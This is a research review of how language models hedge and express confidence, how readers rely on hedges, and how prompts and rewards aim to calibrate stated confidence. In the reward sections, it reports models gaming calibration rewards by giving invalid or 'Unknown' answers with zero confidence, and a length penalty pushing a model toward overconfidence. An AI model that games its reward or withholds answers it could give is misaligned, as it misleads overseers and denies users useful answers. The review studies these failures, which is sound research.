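In practice, models often give reasons for their answers, and these reasons also affect how much readers trust the answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 301 Americans read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the confidence implied by the model's probabilities, which participants never saw.

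With ordinary explanations, participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an average AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, depending on the model, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. The explanations therefore left out information the models had about their errors. Participants also greatly overestimated the accuracy of answers to multiple-choice questions. Some of this overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers sampled the questions across levels of model confidence, so the set included many doubtful answers, and the two models tested on it were right only 55% and 50% of the time.

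In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their actual confidence, and varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, and the shortest replies were single sentences such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Participants' estimates fell with each step from "sure" to "not sure" and rose with the length of the explanation. Longer explanations did not help participants spot errors. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for single sentences, a difference that could be chance.

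The same hedge can therefore convey more confidence when more text follows it. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, an experiment with 308 people, also found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers gave sources or the explanations contained inconsistencies. Like raters who overlook errors in assertive answers, readers apparently take some features of a well-argued answer as evidence that it is right.

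*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* estimated the effect of well-placed hedges by keeping only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, for example those where a model with low confidence said it was "not sure". In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones than with ordinary explanations. Because this was a simulation from existing ratings, no participant used a system that hedged this way throughout, and the result can't show whether people would have learned to trust its hedges.

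The instruction to sound unsure also changed what the explanations claimed. On a question about two carts that stick together after a collision, GPT-3.5 had chosen the right answer, that they have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it added that the carts might move in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Readers may therefore have lost some of their confidence because the arguments were weak, not because of the hedging.

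### How randomly placed hedges can help

Readers may do more than estimate how likely an answer is to be right. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which were adapted from real Microsoft Copilot replies. Four of the eight answers were wrong. For one group, a random half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that". For another, a random half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The third group saw no hedges.

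People who saw AI answers without hedges answered 63.9% of the questions correctly. Those who saw first-person hedges answered 72.8% correctly, a significant improvement. Those who saw impersonal hedges answered 67.9% correctly, which was not significantly better than the result without hedges. The fourth group, which saw no AI answers, did best, with 74.2%.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so the hedges carried no information about which answers were wrong. They probably helped by sending people to better sources. In the group with first-person hedges, participants reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Searching was usually worthwhile, since people without the AI got about three-quarters of the questions right, while the AI got only half right.

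The table shows how hedges affected the percentage of questions that participants answered correctly when the AI was right and when it was wrong. This analysis was exploratory.

| Type of hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 52.0 |
| Impersonal | 94.8 | 83.1 | 32.8 | 48.0 |

A first-person hedge cost readers 3.0 points when the AI was right and gained them 8.4 when it was wrong. If the AI is right with probability p and the hedges fall at random, each one changes readers' accuracy by an average of

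(1 − p) × 8.4 − p × 3.0

percentage points. This is positive only when p is below about 74%. The same calculation for impersonal hedges gives a limit of about 57%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, random first-person hedges would cost readers about 2 points and impersonal ones about 9. The estimates are imprecise, but they show why hedges that help people use an unreliable system could harm them with a more accurate one.

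Kim and colleagues found significant overall effects on agreement and accuracy only for first-person hedges, and they suggest that these hedges have a stronger effect. The evidence for this is mixed, because the groups that saw the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly in accuracy or agreement with the AI. Agreement also fell more in the group that saw impersonal hedges (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than in the group that saw first-person ones (from 79.5% to 73.4%).

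Frequent first-person hedges may have made people warier of the AI's unhedged answers too. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, participants who saw first-person hedges on other answers were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for participants who never saw hedges. The two figures come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is rough.

### Whether readers respond and whether it helps them

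*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compares accurately placed hedges with hedges a model could place itself. The study used recordings of a puzzle task in which a person describes pieces and an AI picks them from a set of 24. The person sees the finished pattern but not the available pieces, so a description such as "the pink piece" may fit several of them. In these recordings, GPT-4.1 chose the right piece only 36% of the time.

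The researchers showed these moves to 210 people in Britain, who played the person giving instructions. Participants rated how confident the AI sounded, then said whether they would accept the move, change it, ask the AI to explain, or give a more specific instruction. All five groups saw the same moves, but the AI's message or the view of the board differed between groups.

| What participants saw | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
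|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 85.5 | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 85.7 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 58.5 | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges placed by the model's uncertainty | 56.6 | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 83.3 | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original message, people accepted wrong moves as often as right ones. For the third group, the researchers used the correct answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. People accepted the hedged moves 34% of the time, compared with 59% for the same moves with only a description. The third group did about as well as people who could see the board.

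In the fourth group, a hedge appeared whenever the model spread its probability widely enough over the candidates when asked which piece the person meant. Participants accepted wrong moves 41% of the time with these hedges and 57% of the time without them, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.22). They accepted right moves 49% of the time with the hedges and 87% without them, but the researchers did not test this difference for significance. This group was no better at telling right moves from wrong ones than the group with descriptions alone.

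The AI sounded about equally unsure in both hedged groups, so participants noticed the hedges in each. Their different results come down to where the hedges fell. A simple model separates the two factors. Suppose readers judge only by wording and accept a plain answer with probability u and a hedged one with probability v. If the model hedges a share h_wrong of its wrong answers and h_right of its right ones, then

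share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted = (u − v) × (h_wrong − h_right)

How much hedges help readers tell right answers from wrong ones depends on how strongly readers respond to them and how well the hedges are placed. An experiment that measures only readers' responses can find a large effect even when hedges don't help them tell right from wrong. For example, suppose readers accept 90% of plain answers and 10% of hedged ones, roughly as in the capital-city game. Sadi and colleagues measured hedging rates of 24.7% for wrong answers and 11.1% for right ones. At those rates, the readers would accept 81% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, despite responding strongly to hedges.

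By this formula, the random hedges in the medical experiment should not have helped, because h_wrong and h_right were equal. They could help only because readers did their own research. Poelitz and colleagues summarise that experiment as finding no improvement in accuracy. This is true of hedged versus unhedged answers within a group, but the group that saw first-person hedges was significantly more accurate than the group that saw none.

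The poor result for the model's own hedges is also weak evidence about how more accurate hedges would perform. On the moves used in the experiment, the model's confidence had an AUROC of only 0.5, which is chance level. About 69% of the moves it hedged were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves, so the hedges gave participants almost no information. Across a wider set of moves, the same kind of uncertainty signal had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.66 for GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so it was still weak on this task in the newer models.

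A precise description of the chosen piece lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without making the AI sound less confident. Adding accurate hedges then lowered acceptance by about as much again. The description's effect didn't depend on the model detecting its own errors, because participants could compare the description with what they had asked for. Where readers can check such details, including them may be more practical than hedging.

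### Readers who take the same word differently

All these averages hide disagreement between readers. Zhou and colleagues draw on 1980s psychological research by David Budescu, Thomas Wallsten and others on how people interpret probability words. These interpretations can differ enormously, even for a common word such as "possible". Yona and colleagues used a survey of such interpretations to test whether their decisiveness scores matched how people typically read a phrase, but a good match doesn't mean that readers agree with one another.

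Suppose 75% of a model's "likely" answers are right, but half of readers take "likely" to mean 60% and the other half take it to mean 90%. Their average interpretation is correct, but each reader is off by 15 points. If readers check any answer they consider less than 80% likely to be right, the first group will check every "likely" answer and the second will check none. No choice of when to say "likely" can suit both groups. Systems trained on simulated readers have the same problem if the simulation reproduces only an average interpretation.

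In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked three online workers per language to sort GPT-4o's expressions of confidence into weak, moderate and strong. Agreement was only fair to moderate, with kappa ranging from 0.26 for Mandarin to 0.45 for English. The workers mostly agreed on which expressions were weak but disagreed about which were moderate and which were strong. A clear hedge such as "I think" may therefore be safer than "It is most likely", which some readers could take as near certainty.

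### Hedges in other languages

Rathi and colleagues had three models answer 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages. Every prompt contained ten example answers, five expressing certainty and five expressing doubt, so the results show which markers the models choose when they have to use one. GPT-4o's choices largely followed the conventions linguists have described. It used weak markers in 59% of Japanese answers, and strong markers in 80% of Mandarin, 53% of German and 42% of English answers.

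When GPT-4o used a strong expression, it was wrong 11% of the time in English, 18% in Mandarin and about 15% on average across the five languages. The larger Llama 3.1 model averaged 39% and the smaller one 49%. GPT-4o also got more questions wrong in Mandarin (24%, compared with 19% in English), so the gap between the two languages doesn't necessarily mean that it is worse at judging its own answers in Mandarin.

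The researchers then gave bilingual speakers a version of the capital-city game with questions in English and their other language. Each person judged markers in both, so the results can't be explained by one language attracting more trusting participants. Participants relied heavily on strengtheners in every language. But they were significantly more likely to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than on their English translations, apparently because people hedge more routinely in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues conclude that this greater reliance cancels out the protection that more frequent hedging might have given Japanese readers.

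However, some of this discounting is reasonable. GPT-4o answered about 77% of the Japanese questions correctly. If it hedged 59% of its answers, about 61% of the hedged answers would be right even if every wrong answer was hedged. A Japanese reader who distrusted every hedge would reject many correct answers. But readers who have learned to treat hedges as routine may also ignore the ones that signal real doubt. A developer who translates an English hedge word for word can't assume that it will prompt as much checking as the original.

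### From the laboratory to everyday use

These experiments probably overstate how much attention people pay to hedges in everyday use. Participants in the capital-city game had little but the wording to judge by, and those in the puzzle study had to say on every move how confident the AI sounded. People who ask a chatbot for a recipe or a summary have no such prompt to notice words like "probably".

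Readers may also check answers more often in experiments than in everyday use. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of medical questions, found that many participants verified the AI's answers even when the interface showed no sign of uncertainty. The researchers suggest that the seriousness of medical questions, general awareness of AI errors and the prominent verification tools on the screen all contributed. Other participants checked nothing because, as one put it, "I trusted the AI". A hedge is unlikely to change the behavior of people who already check everything or nothing.

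People's accounts of their own checking aren't reliable either. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants said they had based their answer on the linked sources about 64% to 72% of the time, depending on the group, but they clicked a link only 31% to 35% of the time. One participant explained that they assumed the answer was right if a link's title agreed with the AI. A study that relies on what people say they would do could therefore overstate how much checking a hedge causes. This particularly concerns the puzzle study, where participants only stated what they would do and never saw the consequences.

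Checking an answer also takes more effort in everyday life than in the capital-city game, where it took no time and lost players no points. When a search takes ten minutes, a reader may reasonably accept a hedged answer about something unimportant, so high reliance on such answers isn't always a mistake.

The AI's error rate could matter even more. It was wrong about half the time in the trivia game and the medical experiment, and nearly two-thirds of the time in the puzzle study. Users have less reason to take an assistant's hedges seriously when it is usually right. Poelitz and colleagues cite Amy Rechkemmer and Ming Yin, who found that a system's observed accuracy has more effect than its stated confidence on whether people accept its advice. The trivia players also learned quickly because they saw the correct result after every round. Everyday users often don't find out that an answer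 was wrong, so they have less chance to learn how far to trust a model's hedges.

Unlike the participants, users can also stop using an assistant that hedges. In the medical experiment, people who saw first-person hedges answered more questions correctly than those who saw no hedges, but they rated their willingness to use the system again lower, at 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25.

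## Can the link be restored? Prompting and training experiments

A model may hedge poorly because it lacks information about which of its answers are doubtful, or because it has that information but no incentive to express it. Attempts to fix the problem help distinguish these causes, and they mostly suggest that models have information they don't express. Training can make stated confidence much better calibrated, and models can learn to hedge answers they would not repeat if asked again. But most tests of the revised hedging use language models instead of human readers, and some training rewards improve calibration by making the answers worse.

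### Prompts that ask for faithful hedges

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten datasets that ranged from trivia to mathematics. It scored the answers with cMFG, a metric on which wording unrelated to a model's confidence can score as high as 0.75. The models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 without a request to hedge, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of five prompts for each model and dataset. The exact wording of the request made little difference.

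The benchmark includes three successive versions of Tülu 3 8B, which allows a comparison of training stages. The last column gives the rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

| Version of Tülu 3 8B | cMFG, no request | cMFG, best prompt | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| After DPO | 0.40 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Final version, after reinforcement learning | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

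The researchers take the rise in the middle column as a sign that reinforcement learning may help models express uncertainty when asked. The rise is small, and nothing similar happened when they weren't asked. The correlation fell sharply after DPO, which would fit the idea that preference training weakens the link between wording and confidence. But the correlation compares averages for whole datasets, not individual answers, so neither column is strong evidence.

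To improve on simple requests, the researchers had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write system prompts (standing instructions). The most successful kind described the model as very good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedges. A further test left out the description and kept the examples. These are the scores on PopQA with the prompts that GPT-4o wrote:

| Model | Simple request | Examples of hedges | Examples and description |
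|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

In three of the four models, the examples alone produced most of the gain. No score is above 0.75, so the models could have reached these levels by using milder wording everywhere. Liu and Cohan later found that such prompts made hedges less distinct in meaning, which is another reason for doubt.

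*MetaFaith* also concludes that methods for calibrating confidence to the facts can harm faithfulness. Two such methods lowered cMFG from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. However, if a model's confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, even the worst possible wording scores 0.25. Most of the lowered scores are below that, so they may have fallen because the methods squeezed confidence into a narrow range, not because the wording changed. A third method, temperature scaling, raised the score in eight of 16 cases and lowered it in five.

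### Rewards that make honest confidence pay

Comparing several confidence signals in one model gives better evidence that its behaviour contains information about its errors that its stated confidence leaves out. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with Llama 3 8B Instruct on TriviaQA. When the model stated its confidence from 0 to 10, the AUROC was 0.59 and the calibration error was 0.35. When confidence was measured by how consistently the model repeated its answers, the AUROC was 0.82 and the calibration error was 0.11.

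A suitable reward can give the model a reason to state that signal. Suppose a model gives an answer with probability p of being right and states a confidence of c. The Brier score, turned into a reward, pays −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. The expected reward is

−p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c²

The derivative of the average reward with respect to the stated confidence c is 2(p − c), which is positive below c = p and negative above it. The average reward is therefore highest at c = p, which makes the reward a proper scoring rule. For an answer that is 70% likely to be right (p = 0.7), stating 70% earns −0.21 on average, stating 100% earns −0.30, and stating 50% earns −0.25. A simpler reward, such as c for a right answer and 1 − c for a wrong one, is not a proper scoring rule. For the same answer, it averages 0.3 + 0.4c, so the model would do best to claim 100%.

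The Brier score has a serious weakness when training can also change the answer. A model that states its confidence honestly earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.21 at p = 0.7. It could instead give an answer it knows to be wrong, state a confidence of zero, and earn 0. Adding one point for a right answer removes this temptation. The expected reward for honesty then becomes

p − p(1 − p) = p²

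which rises with accuracy and is never below zero. At p = 0.7 it is 0.49, while deliberate nonsense still earns 0.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Mehul Damani and colleagues, compares this combination, which uses the Brier score, with one that uses the logarithmic score, ln(c) for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. On a toy prediction task, the model trained with the logarithmic score learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. Its calibration error and accuracy were both 0. The model trained with the Brier score got 34.4% of the predictions right but had a calibration error of 0.02, so it would rank lower if the models were judged on calibration alone.

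*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same behaviour on more realistic questions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 3B with several rewards on four datasets. In one dataset, the questions are about supplied texts. The researchers had removed two of these texts at random, so some questions lacked information needed to answer them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on that dataset.

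| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

Doubling the Brier score changes the expected reward for honesty to p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%, so a model earns more by giving up on any answer that is probably wrong. For the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 65%. Accordingly, accuracy fell most on the hard questions, and some trained models replied "Unknown" with zero confidence. A reader might accept that reply to a hopeless question, but it also replaces answers with a 40% chance of being right, which the model could have given with a hedge.

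Doubling the Brier score left accuracy almost unchanged on one mathematics dataset but reduced it to nearly zero on another. On the second dataset, even a reward that gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly lowered accuracy on easy questions from 53.1% to 33.1%. With a reward combining correctness and the ordinary Brier score, accuracy on those questions was 51.1%. On the first dataset, the model trained with this combined reward was well calibrated, while the model trained for correctness alone was overconfident.

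The combined reward is closely related to a quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points, so that answering pays only when confidence is above the threshold t. Tan and colleagues show that one can build a scoring rule by averaging over many such quizzes. Suppose that stating a confidence of c commits a model to answering every quiz whose threshold is below c. Giving threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t) yields

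right answer: ∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c²

These rewards equal the ones for correctness plus the Brier score. The single quiz teaches a model when to decline, while the average over quizzes also rewards it for stating how sure it is.

### Changing the confidence but not the answer

Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoided the incentive to give up by training confidence separately from answering. The model first wrote its answer, and the training then treated that answer as fixed and adjusted only the confidence that followed, which made the logarithmic score safe to use. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on TriviaQA this way and report substantially better calibration, which carried over to unseen tasks without more training. Since the training targeted only the confidence, this result supports the idea that the model already had usable information about its errors.

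Leng and colleagues tried to remove the bias towards high confidence scores that they found in reward models. Their first method, PPO-M, trains the reward model on extra comparisons that favor high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. Their second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged but adjusts its scores while the language model is trained. High confidence raises the reward for an answer that scores above the recent average and lowers it for one that scores below. They report lower calibration error than with ordinary PPO and similar performance on other tasks.

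PPO-M and PPO-C both did poorly in the *Rewarding Doubt* comparison on TriviaQA. Their calibration errors were 0.33 and 0.36, compared with 0.35 for the untrained model's stated confidence. The AUROC for PPO-M was 0.53, close to chance. These results come from one dataset, in a test by researchers who were proposing a rival method, but there is a plausible explanation for them. Both methods tie confidence to a reward model's estimate of quality, so a convincing wrong answer can still get a higher reward when stated with high confidence. A scoring rule that checks the answer against the truth avoids this problem, but developers can use it only where they know the right answer.

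### Teaching models to hedge

All these rewards act on the model's numerical confidence, but GPT-5's results on SimpleQA showed that a model's numbers can be calibrated when its wording is not. A developer who wants better hedges has to train the wording itself or translate the number into words.

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained a model to match its hedges to its confidence. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and estimated the model's confidence in each answer from how many of the others contradicted it. They then added a hedge that people associate with that level of confidence, such as "likely" for 55% to 70% and "very likely" for 80% to 90%, and fine-tuned the model on its own hedged answers. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because it teaches the model to report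 its consistency rather than its accuracy.

| cMFG on PopQA | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Original model, asked to hedge | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuned, phrase added at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Fine-tuned, hedge within the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The two highest scores are above the 0.75 limit for blanket hedging, so these OLMo models probably adjusted their wording to their confidence at least somewhat. For OLMo 2 13B, the gains carried over to two other trivia sets, with scores of 0.76 and 0.77. After fine-tuning, a single answer conveyed some of the information that had previously required ten samples. The model may still have learned a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a name is rare.

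Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Some of the hedges are also strange. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the tuned model answered that it was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley. This correctly reports low confidence, but in ordinary English it sounds like a denial of something nobody suggested. "One possibility is Bryan Elsley" would be clearer.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, start with numbers and convert them into words afterwards. They train a model to attach a confidence to each sentence, with rewards for matching its consistency, for accuracy and for calibration to the facts. The model also predicts how well its stated confidence matches its consistency. If a response is more faithful than the average for the same question, the training multiplies the faithfulness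 part of its advantage, the signal that reinforces it, by

2 − (predicted match − actual match)²

If the actual match is 0.8, the multiplier is 2 when the model predicted 0.8 and 1.75 when it predicted 0.3. The training thus gives the most weight to responses that are both faithful and accurately judged. Afterwards, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrites the text and replaces the numbers with suitable hedges.

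The researchers trained four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested them on ten datasets. The next table shows the average cMFG*, which covers only the range of confidence a model uses, and the share of correct answers.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B: cMFG* | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Qwen3-8B: cMFG* | Qwen3-8B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
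| *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without the multiplier | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| With the multiplier | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| With the multiplier, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The gains extended beyond trivia. Qwen3-8B's score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 0.59 to 0.87 after training and rewriting. Fine-tuning on hedged answers transferred less well here than in Eikema and colleagues' tests, and it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17 points.

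The reported size of these gains may be unreliable. Llama's ten original scores match its best-prompt scores in *MetaFaith* to two decimal places, and *MetaFaith* used the older cMFG, so the starting point may be on a different scale from the later results. Uniform wording can also score well above 0.75 on cMFG*. A plot of stated against intrinsic confidence on PopQA is better evidence because it shows the improvement at every level of confidence, including the low levels where the original models did badly.

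The results also depended on which questions were used for training. The researchers had picked the 2,000 on which the model rated the match between its hedges and its confidence highest or lowest. When they chose questions at random, Qwen3-8B still reached 0.76 on cMFG*, but its accuracy fell from 55% to 23%. This happened even though the training rewarded correctness, so such a reward does not by itself guarantee that a model stays accurate.

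### Rewriting a finished answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* leaves the original model unchanged. It estimates confidence in an answer, corrects the estimate using questions with known answers, and looks up hedges that convey roughly the corrected level of confidence. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, then rewrites the answer using five of these hedges as a guide. The researchers applied this method to five models, from Mistral 7B to Gemma 4 31B.

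Basing the estimate on agreement among 20 sampled answers reduced the calibration error of the wording by 50% on MMLU, 59% on SQuAD 2.0 (questions about short texts) and 45% on TruthfulQA. A correction fitted on one dataset and used on another still reduced the error by 30% to 62%. Agreement among samples worked better overall than the wording of the original answer, but producing 20 answers to each question takes a lot of computation.

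The correction uses the formula

corrected confidence = σ(w × logit(original confidence) + b)

where σ is the logistic function, logit is its inverse, and w and b are fitted numbers. If w is positive, the formula keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so it can improve calibration without improving discrimination. When the estimate comes from the original wording, the system mostly replaces hedges with milder or stronger ones. Agreement among samples brings in new information and can change which answers get a hedge in the first place.

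The same three language models assigned confidence values to the hedges and scored the rewritten answers. This gave the system an advantage, because it chose phrases using values from the models that would score them. The researchers checked these models against human ratings, but did not measure whether people made better decisions with the rewritten answers.

### Training on what readers conclude

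Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to write long answers, which simulated readers used to forecast the answers to related questions. A proper scoring rule applied to these forecasts determined the model's reward, so the reward was higher when the text led readers to well-placed confidence, whatever phrases it used. They report that the model was better calibrated than models trained for factual accuracy, with similar accuracy, and the improvement carried over to biomedical questions and biographies.

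LACIE (2024), a method by Elias Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, pairs a speaker with a simulated listener. According to Bani-Harouni and colleagues, DPO training rewards the speaker for confidence cues that the listener interprets correctly. Tan and colleagues note that the training also led models to decline more often when unsure, so part of the benefit may come from refusals.

These methods can penalise ambiguous words if the simulated readers disagree as real ones do. In the earlier example, where 75% of "likely" answers are right but readers split evenly between 60% and 90%, the expected Brier penalty is

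0.75 × 0.25 + 0.15² = 0.21

A phrase that everyone reads as 75% would receive a penalty of only 0.1875, so training would favour it over "likely". If the simulation contains only an average reader, who takes "likely" to mean 75%, both phrases receive that same penalty and training would not favour the clearer one.

### Whether people like the repaired answers

Annotators preferred *MetaFaith*'s answers to those from a simple hedging prompt 83% of the time. In the evaluation of the metacognitive training, annotators preferred the rewritten answers to those from Eikema and colleagues' method 95% to 98% of the time on diversity, naturalness, helpfulness and fit with the context. These results suggest that people dislike clumsy or repetitive hedges and that better writing can remove much of the problem.

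But in both studies, annotators chose between two sets of hedged answers, so the results don't show whether people would choose a well-hedged answer over a plain one. Some evidence suggests they wouldn't. In Prolific's votes, better-calibrated answers were slightly less likely to win, and people in the medical experiment were less willing to use a system that hedged in the first person, although it helped them. If a developer taught a model to hedge and then resumed training on such preferences, the model could lose the new hedges.

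These training experiments used research versions of open models, most of them with 13 billion parameters or fewer. They don't show whether any developer trains a deployed assistant this way, or whether the methods would work as well in a model that must also write code, hold conversations and refuse dangerous requests.

### When one repair creates another bias

Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias from a reward can shift optimization pressure onto another. In further runs of their experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, they added a length penalty to the reward. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also became overconfident and got fewer TriviaQA questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice MMLU questions did not change. Neither problem appeared in the runs without the penalty, so the penalty was the cause.

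A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose that length and expressed confidence follow a joint normal distribution in the starting model, each with a variance of 1, and that their correlation is ρ. If the reward adds a points per unit of length and b points per unit of confidence, training with a KL weight of β raises average confidence by

(b + ρa) / β

If a, b and β are all 1 and longer answers tend to sound less confident (ρ = −0.5), confidence rises by 0.5. Removing the reward for length (a = 0) increases the rise to 1, and a penalty of the same size (a = −1) increases it to 1.5. The reward for confidence (b) is the same throughout, but the reward for length had been offsetting part of its effect. This may not fully explain the experiment, since a length penalty could also have cut reasoning or caveats that made the answers more accurate.

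The experiment shows pressure moving from length to confidence. It doesn't show that removing a penalty on hedges would push a model towards longer or more flattering answers, although the argument applies in that direction too. The paper includes the reward-model repair by Fein and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote this paper, among the methods that could have such side effects.

Standard tests of reward models cannot confirm that a bias has been repaired, because they use a fixed collection of answers. Training leads the language model to produce new answers, on which the repaired reward may behave differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on the fixed collection can distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects. They also reviewed 30 published attempts to remove reward biases and found that none reported enough evidence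 to confirm success.

They recommend testing a repaired reward with at least two starting models, either by training the models with it or by sampling many answers and keeping the one it scores highest. Researchers would then report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside accuracy. If the repair is aimed at hedges, they would also need to check which answers the resulting model hedges, because a reward model that no longer penalises "I'm not sure" could still produce a language model that hedges right answers at least as often as wrong ones.
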